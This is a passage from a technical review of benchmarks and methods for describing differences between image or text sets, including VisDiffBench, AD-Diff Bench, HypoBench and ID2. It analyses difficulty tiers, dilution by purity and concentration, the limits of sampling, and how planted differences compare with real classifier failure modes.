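| VisDiff | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.61, 0.80 |
| ImageSet2Text | 0.90, 0.99 | 0.77, 0.89 | 0.66, 0.82 |

The gain is largest for first answers on the hard tier, at 5 percentage points. This is a total of 2.5 points over 50 pairs. A different run of VisDiff had already reached 0.63. The VisDiff figures in this comparison are identical to the published ones, so Riccio and colleagues probably reused them without rerunning the system.

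Their trial on a smaller sample shows that such scores can be unstable. The version they adopted had an Acc@1 of 0.90 and an Acc@5 of 1.00 on 15 pairs, five from each tier, but its averages over the tiers are 0.78 and 0.90 on all 150 pairs. The 80 per cent threshold also suits VisDiffBench, where nearly every picture in A is supposed to show the planted difference. A property that holds for only half of a set would never reach the proposer.

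Bisht and colleagues presented CCDiff at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It first collects candidate concepts from a specialist vocabulary or a small captioning model, then filters them into a separate pool for each set. The comparison builds on canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of two groups of measurements that vary together most strongly. CCDiff instead looks for directions in which the correlation between the sets is low, and treats these as differences. In its final ranking, it also ranks concepts higher if they represent their own set well.

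Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff is more than twice as fast as earlier methods, uses no language-model tokens and "matches or exceeds" them in accuracy on VisDiffBench and other data. Its overall accuracy could match theirs even if it did better than they did on easy pairs and worse on hard ones. The source of the concepts probably matters most on the hard tier, because a method whose vocabulary contains "watch" but no brand names can't produce "men wearing Rolex watches", however good its statistics are.

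### Tiers and proposers on AD-Diff Bench

Truetsch and colleagues used their own expert knowledge to sort the 180 web pairs of AD-Diff Bench into three difficulty levels of 60 pairs each. To check the levels, they ran a two-stage system whose proposer works directly from the images. As on VisDiffBench, scores fell as the intended difficulty rose, with an Acc@1 of 0.84 on the easy pairs, 0.75 on the medium ones and 0.59 on the hard ones.

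These scores are almost the same as VisDiff's 0.88, 0.75 and 0.61, but the similarity means little because the pictures, proposer, ranker, judge and definition of "easy" all differ. Both sets in an AD-Diff pair show the same type of object, so AD-Diff lacks contrasts like dogs versus cats, the kind that defines VisDiffBench's easy tier. Many of AD-Diff's easy pairs would probably count as medium in VisDiffBench. A similar score on finer differences would suggest progress since 2023, but measuring it would require running both systems on the same pairs.

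All the proposers in the following table use the same open model, Qwen3-VL-30B, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the pictures are given to the model. The scores are averages over three runs, again with Acc@1 first.

| System | Web-scraped | Annotation-filtered | CLIP-filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, pictures | 0.73, 0.88 | 0.56, 0.78 | 0.64, 0.80 |
| Two-stage, captions | 0.70, 0.83 | 0.60, 0.83 | 0.63, 0.81 |
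| Two-stage, subtracted embeddings | 0.33, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.28 | 0.41, 0.55 |
| Single pass over pictures | 0.64, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.70 | 0.49, 0.62 |

Systems now score about the same whether they use pictures or captions. Using pictures scores 3 points higher on the web pairs, while using captions scores 4 points higher on the annotation-filtered pairs. Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to newer models, which accept many separate images and so no longer need them shrunk into a grid. Using pictures directly is also simpler because it skips the captioning step.

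On the web pairs, the single pass's Acc@1 is 9 points below the two-stage version's, but its Acc@5 is only 3 points lower. It usually finds the difference but ranks it too low. On the CLIP-filtered pairs, its Acc@1 is 15 points lower and its Acc@5 is 18 points lower, so the right hypothesis is often missing from its top five.

Truetsch and colleagues suggest that the single pass can't rank sparse differences properly because it receives a small sample, but a more likely reason is that the model combines evidence from 200 pictures in one pass less reliably than a ranker that scores each picture separately and averages the results. The web-scraped and CLIP-filtered sets contain 100 pictures each, and the single pass receives all of them, so it has the same data as the ranker. It can miss most of the data only on the annotation-filtered part, where sets have up to 8,000 pictures, and there its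 first answers are only 3 points behind. The two-stage version also benefits from pooling hypotheses from three rounds.

The driving pictures are difficult in ways that the tiers don't measure. Many patches are low-resolution, blurred by motion or too dark. The models may also be less suited to such pictures because they were trained mainly on images from the web. Truetsch and colleagues consider the annotation-filtered part the hardest because many of its differences are hard to see, and most of their systems score lowest on it. The single pass does worse on the CLIP-filtered part. With captions, Acc@5 on the annotation-filtered part is 0.83, the same as on the web pairs.

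### What makes a hard pair hard

The published list of VisDiffBench sentences allows a closer look at what the hard tier demands. Its 50 pairs pose several unrelated problems:

| What a system must do | Examples from the hard tier | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Name something visible | Rolex and Omega watches; Korean hanboks and Japanese kimonos; Art Deco and Brutalist buildings | A model that knows more names |
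| Notice a small detail | Matte and glossy lipstick; buttercream and fondant; round and square glasses | Sharper pictures or better-aimed captions |
| Infer something that pictures barely show | Diesel and electric trucks; free verse and sonnets; classical violin and fiddle | Clues in the surroundings, or text in the picture |
| Recognise ordinary objects and actions | Fedoras and baseball caps; vinyl records and CDs; free throws and slam dunks | Little beyond what a medium pair needs |

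A newer captioning model that can name more brands, garments and architectural styles will raise the hard score even if the proposer gets no better at comparing sets. VisDiff already found "Men wearing Rolex watches" and "Sushi with salmon" in 2023, though a model may have read the Rolex name on the dial.

Pairs that depend on something a picture barely shows are a bigger problem. A fiddle and a violin, for example, are usually the same instrument played in different styles of music. The search results will still differ, probably because classical violinists more often wear formal dress and sit in concert halls. "Musicians in formal dress" would then be an accurate description of set A. But the judge, which is given only the sentences, would probably give it no credit, because the reference description is about playing classical violin. To score, a system has to infer the style of music from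 the clothes.

Someone investigating a classifier's errors would usually want a description of the visible difference instead. If the classifier fails on musicians in formal dress, the developer can use that description to decide which pictures to collect, whereas "classical violin" is a guess about the cause. The benchmark rewards a system for guessing the search query behind the pictures, and on pairs like this the query doesn't describe the visible difference.

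Trucks raise the same issue. Diesel and electric trucks can look alike from a distance, but pictures labelled "electric truck" probably show newer designs, and some may have the word "electric" on the side. A system could truthfully answer "older trucks" and fail to match the reference answer. If the pictures in five of the 50 hard pairs held no clue to the reference difference, even a perfect observer would lose up to 10 points on the tier. Nobody has established how many such pairs there are. The annotators' score of 76 per cent is for the whole benchmark, so it doesn't give a ceiling for the hard tier.

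The wording of the descriptions adds further difficulty. In one hard pair, the description of B is "hand-painted ceramic plates", which also fits A because porcelain is a type of ceramic. A system that answers "ceramic plates" has described both sets correctly but found no difference between them.

Some pairs in the easy tier have the reverse problem of differing in more than one way. Besides men playing basketball and women playing volleyball, the tier includes "Stars in the night sky" against "Clouds in the day sky", "Boats in a marina" against "Cars in a parking lot", and "Towers in a city" against "Houses in a suburb". A second difference makes the sets easier to tell apart but gives the system more ways to miss full credit. For example, "Night sky" separates the two sky sets but leaves out the stars, so the judge might give it only half a point. This may explain part of the gap between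 VisDiff's Acc@1 of 0.88 and its Acc@5 of 0.99 on the easy tier, since a list of five has room for both differences.

Acc@5 on the easy tier had already reached 0.99 and 1.00 in 2023, so the tier can hardly separate good systems any more. It can still identify a weak one, such as the embedding proposer, which scored 0.69.

### Changing one difficulty at a time

For texts, *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) controls difficulty more closely. Alongside real data, it has five groups of synthetic tasks, on subjects such as college admissions and presidential elections. The researchers first choose a hidden rule that links features to an outcome, then have a language model write texts that express the features. One admission rule accepts students who have at least one publication and an A in maths, and also first-generation students with a B+ or higher. If the admitted students form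 set A and the rejected ones set B, the task resembles set difference captioning, except that the answer is a whole rule.

Liu and colleagues can adjust five things:

- **Noise.** They flip some outcomes at random, which puts those texts in the wrong group.
- **Number of features.** More properties are related to the outcome, so there is more to find.
- **Depth.** The rule combines features, so that a publication may count only together with a good grade.
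- **Distractors.** The texts contain features that have no effect on the outcome.
- **Subtlety.** Some texts state a feature outright, almost like a row in a table. Others only hint at it. For instance, a voter's support for the Democrats may appear as dismay at criticism of a Supreme Court decision, followed by doubts about gun rights.

(The last example is the researchers' own, and its politics are muddled, since the decision in question favours conservatives. A system that failed to read it as support for the Democrats would have some excuse.)

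The score, called the hypothesis discovery rate, multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of the true features that the system found. The second is the average rating, from 0 to 1, that GPT-4o gives to the relationships the system described for those features. Suppose a rule has four features, and a system finds three of them, with ratings of 1, 1 and 0.5. Its score is

(3 / 4) × (2.5 / 3) = 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.625

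Invented features do not lower the score, just as wrong guesses further down the list don't lower Acc@k.

The best model recovered 93.8 per cent of the hidden hypotheses in the simplest cases and 38.8 per cent as the tasks got harder. These early 2025 figures can't be compared directly with VisDiffBench scores, because full credit requires recovering every feature of a rule. The design can still be reused, because if a system's score falls when only the number of distractors rises, the distractors are the cause. VisDiffBench's medium and hard tiers differ in subjects, required knowledge, visibility of the difference and wording, so a 14-point drop between them can't be attributed to any one of these.

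A search engine can't supply pictures with such controlled variation, but an image generator might. It could produce the same scene many times, making the one differing detail smaller or less distinct each time. Both sets would come from the same generator, which avoids comparing synthetic pictures with photographs. But success on generated scenes might not carry over to real ones.

### Reading a tier score

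Dunlap and colleagues write that VisDiff accurately identifies 61 per cent of the hard differences with its first answer. However, the judge gives half credit, so the score is not the percentage of pairs solved. An Acc@1 of 0.61 on 50 pairs is 30.5 points, which could come from 30 full matches and one half match, or from 11 full matches and 39 half matches. VisDiff therefore fully solved between 11 and 30 of the hard pairs with its first answer. For Acc@5, the same calculation gives between 30 and 40.

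Tier scores are most useful for comparing systems on the same pairs with the same judge, provided the gap is larger than the sampling error of 50 pairs. They can also show where a method breaks down. For example, the embedding proposer's sharp drop between easy and medium is more informative to a developer than its average score. GPT-4 wrote the 50 hard pairs when asked for difficult examples, and these were then corrected by hand. They are not a random sample of subtle differences, so a score of 0.61 on them is not the chance that a system will find a subtle difference in somebody's own data.

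The human annotations would allow a less subjective difficulty scale. Three people described each pair before they saw the answer, so one could sort the pairs by how many of the three noticed the planted difference. A system's score on the pairs that all three missed would be a fairer measure of its ability to find differences that people overlook. With only three annotators the scale would be coarse, and a pair that all three missed might have a bad reference description, but someone could check those pairs one by one.

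Even a better scale of this kind would leave out how common a property is within its set. In all three tiers, nearly every picture in A is supposed to show the planted difference, whether it is a dog or a type of yoga pose. The searches in the hard tier make the difference more specific without making it less common. A developer looking for the cause of a model's errors often needs to find a property that is easy to recognise but appears in only a small share of the pictures. Ambulances, for example, are easy to describe once noticed, but Truetsch and colleagues count only 42 among the 784,444 labelled vehicles in nuImages.

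## Diluted differences: purity and concentration

Researchers can make a benchmark pair harder by weakening its existing difference. Dunlap and colleagues swapped some images between A and B, and they call the setting that controls this swapping "purity". Truetsch and colleagues added a second method, which mixes images from a third set into both A and B. They call the remaining share of original images "concentration".

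Swapping images between the two sets imitates a difference in how often something appears. In their example, pedestrians in two cities might both wear hats, but more often in one city. Adding unrelated images to both sets imitates a difference found in only some of the images in one set. Their example is a new fashion for pink cars, which would appear only in the newer of two image collections, where most cars would still be other colours.

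### What each setting does to validity

Suppose that a property is true of everything in A and nothing in B, so its validity is 1. If a share s of each set is swapped with the other, the property is true of 1 − s of A and s of B:

V = (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s

Purity measures how much of the planted difference remains after items are swapped between A and B. It is 1 when nothing has been swapped and 0 when half of each set has. If a property was true of all of A and none of B, swapping 30 per cent of each set leaves it true of 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, and the purity is the difference, 0.4. If the original validity was below 1, the new validity is the original multiplied by the purity, so a validity of 0.8 falls to 0.4 at a purity of 0.5. The distance of the AUROC from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor.

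For concentration, let n_S be the number of original images in a set and n_D the number added:

c = n_S / (n_S + n_D)

Adding 300 images to a set of 100 gives a concentration c of 0.25. Because the added images come from the same source in both sets, their contributions cancel out on average, and validity falls to c times its original value. If the added images lack the property, a fraction c of the images in A have it and none in B do.

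Equal validity can therefore mean quite different sets:

| Setting | True of A | True of B | Validity | Average count in 20 items from A and 20 from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 0% | 1 | 20 and 0 |
| Purity 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 15 and 5 |
| Concentration 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 10 and 0 |
| Purity 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 11 and 9 |
| Concentration 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0.1 | 2 and 0 |

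At low purity, the proposer's input contains many examples of the property, but it is very hard to tell which set has more. At low concentration, the input contains only a few examples, all from A, which are easy to miss among the other images.

A ranker that reliably detects whether each image has the property would confirm a low-concentration difference more easily than a low-purity one. With 100 images per set and a validity of 0.1, the standard error is 0.07 at low purity and 0.03 at low concentration. Dividing the validity by these gives t-values of 1.4 and 3.3, so only the low-concentration difference is convincing.

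### How accuracy falls

Dunlap and colleagues tested VisDiff on the 50 hard web pairs at several levels of purity, with three runs each. Acc@1 fell from 63 per cent on intact sets to 49 per cent at a purity of 0.4, and to nearly 0 at a purity of 0. They describe the drop at 0.4 as modest and VisDiff as robust to noise.

A purity of 0.4 is still a large difference. In a sample of 20 images from each set, about 14 from A and 6 from B will have the property, and A will have more in over 99 per cent of samples. At a purity of 0.1, A has more in only about 68 per cent of samples, and B has more in about 21 per cent. VisDiff also discards hypotheses whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets. With 100 images per set, even a perfect yes/no detector would usually fail this test at a purity below about 0.14.

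Truetsch and colleagues used the 39 of their annotation-filtered pairs that had enough additional images to bring the concentration below 0.001. They chose added images similar to the originals so that the planted images would not stand out. For some pairs, the added images could come from the reference set, but never from the target set.

Accuracy stayed roughly level as concentration fell to about 0.5, then dropped quickly. None of the systems could reliably describe differences at very low concentrations. The results for purity were similar, except that the single-pass system, which did badly at low concentration, did well at low purity.

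SynD5 also mixes on-topic and off-topic texts, but its on-topic share is 60 to 100 per cent, above the level at which the image systems began to fail.

Some evidence suggests that a two-stage system can find weak differences in real data. Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston, where the AUROC values were close to 0.5, and found that the dataset's annotations or outside statistics supported all eight top hypotheses. Some of that support is indirect. For "people wearing t-shirts", they cite average yearly temperatures of 27.8 °C in Singapore and 11.0 °C in Boston, which make the difference plausible but don't show what the people in the pictures wore. Five of the eight hypotheses concern construction, so the list contains fewer than eight separate findings.

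### A correct answer when no difference is left

At a purity of 0, half of each set has moved to the other and the two sets are statistically the same. The single-pass system still named the original difference in 35 per cent of cases. With only 39 pairs, the margin of error could be as large as 15 percentage points, but that would not explain the result if the true rate were 0.

Truetsch and colleagues attribute this to clusters. Suppose A showed pedestrians with umbrellas and B showed pedestrians with prams. After the swap, each set contains both groups in equal numbers. A model given 100 images from each set can still recognise the two groups and report umbrellas as a difference, although they are now equally common in both. The judge, which is not given the images, awards this answer full credit.

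On real data, the same answer would be a false positive. A developer who asked how two cities differ would get the false answer that people in one city carry more umbrellas.

The two-stage systems avoid this mistake because their ranker averages a hypothesis's scores over each full set. When the sets are alike, the averages are also alike, so the umbrella hypothesis has no advantage.

If the 35 per cent refers to first answers, the model may have been naming one of the planted groups more often than that. Nothing in the shuffled sets shows which group originally belonged to A, so a model that picked one of the two at random would be right only half the time, and would have to name a planted group in about 70 per cent of cases to score 35 per cent. The naming rate could be lower if the target groups tend to be more noticeable than the reference groups.

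This makes the system's good results at other low purities hard to interpret, since they may come partly from recognising clusters rather than comparing the sets. One way to check would be to swap A and B and run the system again. A system that compares the sets should change its answer, while one that only names the most striking group will often repeat it. Truetsch and colleagues prefer low concentration as a test because systems seem less able to do well on it without comparing the sets.

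### Why systems miss rare differences

A proposer can't describe something it has never seen. In three rounds of 20, the two-stage systems read 60 images from A. If a share c of A has the property, the chance that at least one of those images shows it is

1 − (1 − c)⁶⁰

One example among 20 images may not be enough for a proposer to detect a pattern, so the table also gives the chance of two appearing in the same round. The last row uses the share of ambulances among the nuImages vehicles.

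| Concentration | At least one example in 60 images | At least two in the same round of 20 | At least one in a single pass over 100 images | Images needed for a 95% chance of one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 94% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 45% | 5% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.06% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 0.000054 | 0.3% | under 0.001% | 0.5% | about 56,000 |

Sampling explains the failures at 0.001 and below, where the proposer's sample usually contains no example of the property. It can't explain why accuracy starts to fall once the level drops below 0.5, since even at 0.1 the sample will almost certainly contain several examples. At that level, the proposer's ten hypotheses may all describe other things in the images.

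It also can't explain why the single pass does worse than the two-stage systems. The single pass reads 100 images from A, against 60 for the two-stage systems, so it is more likely to come across a rare property. Truetsch and colleagues credit the ranker for the two-stage systems' better results, as they do on the intact sets.

The ranker also has a limit, which comes from how it uses graded scores. If 100 original images per set are diluted to a concentration of 0.01, each set has 10,000 images. Even if every relevant image scores higher than all the others, the correct hypothesis has an AUROC of only about 0.505. The other 9,900 images in each set are unrelated to the difference, but their scores still vary, which gives the AUROC a standard error of 0.004 if the added images are drawn separately for A and B. The best of 30 irrelevant hypotheses will then typically reach about 0.508 and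 rank above the correct one.

A detector that answers yes or no would do better here. If it wrongly answers yes for 1 per cent of irrelevant images, it will return about 199 yeses in A and 100 in B, a difference far too large to be chance. For sparse differences, it may therefore work better than graded scores, even though graded scores did better on VisDiffBench's intact hard pairs.

### Possible remedies

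Sampling more images would make the proposer more likely to find a rare difference, but it would also give the ranker many more hypotheses that look good by chance. For a 95 per cent chance of sampling an ambulance, a proposer that reads 20 images at a time would need about 2,800 rounds. At ten hypotheses per round, the ranker would receive 28,000 hypotheses.

Dunlap and colleagues found little improvement after the third round, but they tested intact sets, where nearly every image in A shows the difference. Extra rounds should help more when the property is rare. Asking for more hypotheses from the same material is less promising. When Riccio and colleagues asked for 30 differences at once, the proposals began to include irrelevant interpretations, so they switched to two rounds of 15. The 80 per cent threshold for their set summaries would exclude a rare difference anyway.

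Shen and colleagues feed the best hypotheses from one round into the next so that the proposer can refine them. On their intact chest X-ray pairs, this raised Acc@1 from 0.33 to 0.44 with five hypotheses fed back and to 0.46 with ten. The gains levelled off around the third round. The score for the whole list hardly changed, going from 0.87 to 0.89 with five and 0.86 with ten, so refinement mostly improved the first answer and seldom found a difference that had been missing from the list. Refinement is therefore unlikely to help with a property that no sample has shown yet.

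Another option is to group similar images first and then sample from each group. If the nuImages vehicles were sorted into 1,000 groups and all 42 ambulances fell in one group of average size, they would make up about 5 per cent of it. A sample of 60 images from that group would include at least one ambulance 96 per cent of the time, but the proposer would first have to look at the right group. If the reference set had the same vehicles without the ambulances, the group would contain 784 vehicles from A and 742 from B, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With about 20,000 groups, the ambulances could fill a group by themselves and stand out, provided the grouping method doesn't put them in with white vans. Neither Dunlap and colleagues nor Truetsch and colleagues tested this.

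The best evidence for a remedy comes from text. The autoencoder method of Jiang and colleagues processes every text, so it can't miss a property by sampling texts that lack it. It recovered planted combinations at a concentration of 0.01, though within a single collection and not as a difference between two. In comparisons of model outputs, Jiang and colleagues report that it found larger differences at lower cost than two methods in which a language model compared corresponding texts and then summarised or clustered the differences.

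Even so, the method ranks concepts by how much their frequency differs, and a rare property can't differ by much. A concept found in 1 per cent of A and none of B ranks below every concept with a gap of 2 percentage points. Kempf and colleagues generated 40 hypotheses with their version, up from 10 in the original. The longer list leaves more room for small differences but gives the user more to check. CCDiff, the statistical method of Bisht and colleagues, may have a similar problem, since it favours concepts that represent their own set well.

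### ID2: differences that depend on the prompt

Some differences are rare because they occur only under certain conditions. In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) look for such differences between two image generators. For example, one generator may add flames when a prompt mentions anger, while the other doesn't. A system has to name both the visual attribute (flames) and the kind of prompt that triggers it (strong emotions).

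Their benchmark, ID2, short for Input-Dependent Differences, has 60 planted differences. The researchers built each one as follows.

1. They chose an attribute and a group of concepts, such as neon colours and peaceful scenes.
2. GPT-4o wrote 50 prompts about those concepts that didn't mention the attribute, plus a copy of each that did.
3. A single image generator turned each prompt and its altered copy into three pairs of images, which gave 150 images on each side.
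4. They added distractors, pairs of images from 200 random prompts. Both images in a distractor pair came from the same prompt and differed only in the random starting point.

The planted difference in ID2 has a concentration of 50 / 250 = 0.2 when counted by prompts, well below the level at which accuracy dropped on AD-Diff Bench. But ID2 matches its images by prompt, so a system can compare two pictures of the same lake, one of which has neon colours. This removes most of the ordinary variation between images.

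The researchers also built a system for the task, CompCon. A model looks at the images for one prompt at a time and lists attributes that appear more on one side. CLIP then checks each attribute against the images for every prompt and calculates the share of prompts for which it separates the two sides. A small share is enough, as long as it is clearly above zero. GPT-4o judged the answers on the usual scale of 0, 0.5 and 1:

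| System | Attribute, first answer | Attribute, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Phrase counts in captions | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Language model reading captions in one pass | 0.08 | 0.24 |

CompCon leads VisDiff by 13 points on first answers but only 6 on the best of five, which is weak evidence that it is better, given only 60 differences. The language model that read everything in one pass did worst by far. It had to find the differences, count how often each occurred and describe the prompts. Four doctoral students who examined a sample of the sets did much better, writing down a matching attribute in 36 of 40 annotations.

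Two further tests suggest why CompCon copes with sparse differences. When the model had to guess without seeing the images for 25 per cent of the data, its first-answer score fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. The model needs to propose an attribute only once, because CLIP then checks for it across the whole dataset. In the second test, random attributes unrelated to the images separated the two sides for at most 1 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for real attributes. With matched images, chance differences stay small enough for a rare real difference to stand out.

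CompCon's second stage makes a rare difference more common. A language model compares prompts that trigger the attribute with prompts that don't, and describes what sets them apart. It then writes 25 new prompts that fit the description, and the two generators produce images for them. The share of these prompts that show the difference indicates how good the description is, and the results feed into the next round. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two real generators, PixArt and SDXL-Lightning, this stage raised the share of prompts that led to wet streets only in PixArt's images from 8 to 52 per cent, and the share that led to circular mandala designs in SDXL-Lightning's images from 12 to 76 per cent.

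A company with a fixed archive of driving images can't generate more real ambulances in this way. A variant of CompCon retrieves similar prompts from a large existing bank, and a similar search of the archive could find more ambulances once somebody has noticed the first one.

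## How planted differences compare with real failure modes

To look for a failure mode, a developer can put the inputs a model got wrong into set A and those it got right into set B, then ask a system what distinguishes A. The pairs in VisDiffBench have the same form, but nearly every picture in A shows the planted difference and few in B do. A model's errors, however, usually have many unrelated causes, and the model also gets some of the difficult inputs right.

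### The validity of a failure mode

Three numbers determine how large a failure mode looks in such a comparison. Its prevalence p is the share of all inputs that have the property. The model's error rate is e₁ on those inputs and e on all inputs together. Errors on inputs with the property make up p × e₁ of the data, and all errors make up e, so the property is true of p × e₁ / e of set A. By the same reasoning, it is true of p(1 − e₁) / (1 − e) of set B. The validity is the difference between these shares:

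V = p × e₁ / e − p(1 − e₁) / (1 − e) = p(e₁ − e) / (e(1 − e))

The formula assumes that A and B contain all of the model's errors and correct answers, or random samples of them. It also assumes that the property is either true or false of each input and that the detector makes no mistakes. A real detector would usually measure a smaller difference.

Dunlap and colleagues applied VisDiff to the real errors of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Set A contained the images that both models got wrong, and set B contained correctly classified images. VisDiff ranked "humanized object items" first and "people interacting with objects" second. To test whether people make images harder to classify, the researchers compared the models' accuracy on images with and without people, using only classes with roughly equal numbers of each. ResNet-50 was right on 67.24 per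 cent of the images with people and 69.96 per cent of those without.

With equal numbers of both kinds, p is 0.5, e₁ is 0.3276 and e is 0.3140:

V = 0.5 × (0.3276 − 0.3140) / (0.3140 × 0.6860) = 0.03

This validity is for ResNet-50's errors, whereas VisDiff's set A contained only images that both models missed. The paper also gives accuracy for an "ensemble" of the two models, 74.86 per cent on images with people and 77.32 per cent on images without. It doesn't define the ensemble, but these accuracies are so much higher than either model's that the ensemble may count an image as correct when at least one model gets it right. If so, its errors are the images both models missed, and V is again about 0.03.

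For an invented case, suppose that 1 per cent of a classifier's images show dense fog. It gets 90 per cent of those wrong and 10 per cent of all others. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108, so

V = 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.108) / (0.108 × 0.892) = 0.08

The classifier is nearly useless in fog, but only about one in twelve of its errors are on foggy images. The table compares both cases with an intact planted pair. It also includes a version of the fog case in which the classifier is more accurate on images without fog.

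| Case | Share of errors with the property | Share of correct answers with the property | Validity | AUROC with a perfect yes/no detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, ResNet-50 | 52.2% | 49.0% | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Fog, 10% errors elsewhere | 8.3% | 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Fog, 1% errors elsewhere | 47.6% | 0.1% | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Intact planted pair | nearly all | almost none | near 1 | near 1 |

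A failure mode can have a validity of 1 only if it explains every error and the model fails on every input that fits it. The first two cases resemble a purity of 0.03 and a concentration of 0.08, well below the level of about 0.5 at which accuracy on diluted pairs began to fall.

The third row shows that the same failure mode is easier to find in a more accurate model, because set A contains fewer other errors. But the developer also has fewer errors to examine. Out of 100,000 images, the less accurate classifier gets 10,800 wrong and the more accurate one gets 1,890 wrong.

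Validity is also a poor measure of how serious a failure mode is. Suppose that half of the first classifier's images were taken indoors, and that its error rate was 12.4 per cent indoors and 9.2 per cent outdoors. "Taken indoors" would then have the same validity as "dense fog", 0.08, although one describes a slight weakness and the other a near-total failure. A ranker that sorts by validity would place them next to each other. A developer can tell them apart by calculating the error rate among all images that fit each description, which would be 12.4 per cent for indoor images and 90 per cent for fog.

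A validity of 0.03 is too small for a proposer to notice in its sample. If 20 images were drawn from each set, with the shares in the first row, A's sample would have more images with people than B's about 52 per cent of the time, and fewer about 36 per cent of the time. VisDiff may have had stronger evidence, because its sets weren't limited to the balanced classes. It may also tend to propose people as a difference whatever the images show. Similar phrases were among its top results in two other comparisons, described below. If the sets are large enough, the ranker can then confirm a generic guess that the sample gave the proposer little reason to make.

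### AUROC on real and planted pairs

The published AUROC values point the same way as the formula, though none of the real comparisons in this table uses a model's errors:

| Comparison | Description | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: penguins and seals | "penguins standing together" | 1.00 |
| Planted: tango and waltz | "tango dancing" | 0.98 |
| Planted: yoga and meditation | "Women doing yoga poses" | 0.87 |
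| Planted: free verse and sonnets | "free verse poetry" | 0.85 |
| Real: Stable Diffusion 2 and 1 | "vibrant colors" | 0.72 |
| Real: Stable Diffusion 2 and 1 | "artworks placed on stands or in frames" | 0.64 |
| Real: pedestrians in Singapore and Boston | Work vests, construction zones, T-shirts | 0.541 to 0.547 |

Dunlap and colleagues compared the second version of the image generator Stable Diffusion with the first. They generated images from the same prompts with both versions, so the images were matched, as in ID2. A developer who compares errors with correct answers does not have matched pairs, because each input is in only one of the sets.

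The Singapore and Boston values belong to three of the lower-ranked descriptions from Truetsch and colleagues, so the best descriptions for that pair scored higher. These values also come from a different ranker, SigLIP 2, which may separate the same sets more or less sharply than CLIP. The planted examples were chosen to illustrate successes, but the failures that Dunlap and colleagues published alongside them also have high AUROC values, from 0.69 to 0.99.

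One of those failures shows that a wrong description can still get a moderately high AUROC. For the bonsai trees in cascade style, VisDiff's top answer was "Repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which describes the captions, not the shape of the trees. Its AUROC, computed with CLIP, was 0.74, higher than that of any of the five published differences between the Stable Diffusion versions. With 100 pictures in each set, 0.74 is too high to be chance, so CLIP's scores probably reflect a real difference that isn't the one described. A developer who saw only the AUROC might think VisDiff had described the difference correctly.

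### Many true differences at once

A planted pair has one reference description, but a model can fail in several ways. VisDiff's other three top descriptions for the ResNet errors concerned electrical goods, market scenes and household objects in odd places. All five could be true and still be overlapping descriptions of a single problem, such as cluttered scenes with many objects. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues similarly note that hidden fees and extra charges for carry-on bags could both explain low ratings in airline reviews, and that a system should ideally report both. Acc@k gives no extra credit for a second true difference.

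When there are several failure modes, each one also makes the others harder to find. If fog, glare and motion blur each account for 8 per cent of the errors in set A, 92 per cent of those errors are unrelated to fog. The developer can't remove the other failure modes first without knowing what they are.

### Properties that are hard to name or caption

The top ResNet description, "humanized object items", could refer to dolls, toys with faces or objects that people are holding. A planted difference starts as a short phrase, so a short phrase can always express it. A real failure mode may not be expressible this way. ImageNet counts only one label per picture as correct, so a classifier may fail on a photograph of a desk because it names the keyboard when the label is "mouse". A caption that lists the objects on the desk would not reveal this problem. Finding it requires comparing the picture,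 the label and the model's answer, but VisDiff's proposer doesn't receive the label or the answer.

The chest X-ray experiments of Shen and colleagues suggest that a system's score depends heavily on the text the proposer receives. RadDiff normally uses reports written by a model, and its first answers scored 0.23 on the 13 hard pairs. With reports by radiologists, a similar version of the system scored 0.42. But the researchers had sorted the X-rays into sets by searching the radiologists' reports. The text therefore already contained the planted difference, and a developer looking for an unknown failure mode has no such text.

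Sorting images by their reports also limits which differences the benchmark can contain. When Shen and colleagues applied RadDiff to models that identify a patient's race from an X-ray, RadDiff attributed the models' success to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. Radiologists write reports mainly about the patient's condition, so a benchmark built from them probably has few pairs that differ in how the images were taken.

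### Specialist images

VisDiff's first answers averaged 0.75 on VisDiffBench but 0.0175 on the 57 chest X-ray pairs of Shen and colleagues, a total of one point across all the pairs. The best of its first five answers averaged 0.035. The differences in these pairs were also planted, and radiologists had reviewed the sets, so weak or unknown differences don't explain the low score. Some of the drop may be due to the proposer, since Shen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, while the original system used GPT-4.

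Medical versions of the captioning model and ranker raised the score to 0.29, and the full RadDiff system reached 0.47. A score on everyday photographs is therefore a poor guide to results on specialist images, even when the task is otherwise the same.

Answers about specialist material are also harder to check. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues note that it takes medical training to judge reliably whether someone's account of a drug experience mentions psychedelics.

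### Correlation without cause

The makers of a planted pair know why an item is in set A, because they assigned it there based on the planted property. In a failure analysis, set A contains the images a model got wrong, and a property that is common among them may have nothing to do with why the model got them wrong.

The ResNet result has several possible explanations. A person may cover part of the object, or the photographer may have stood further back to fit the person in, which makes the object smaller. Photographs of people may also contain more objects that compete for the label. Each explanation would produce the same accuracy gap but need a different remedy. For example, more training images with people might not help if the problem is small objects. VisDiffBench has no pairs that differ in how large an object appears. A developer could compare images with and without people in which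 the object is equally large, or edit the people out and run the classifier again.

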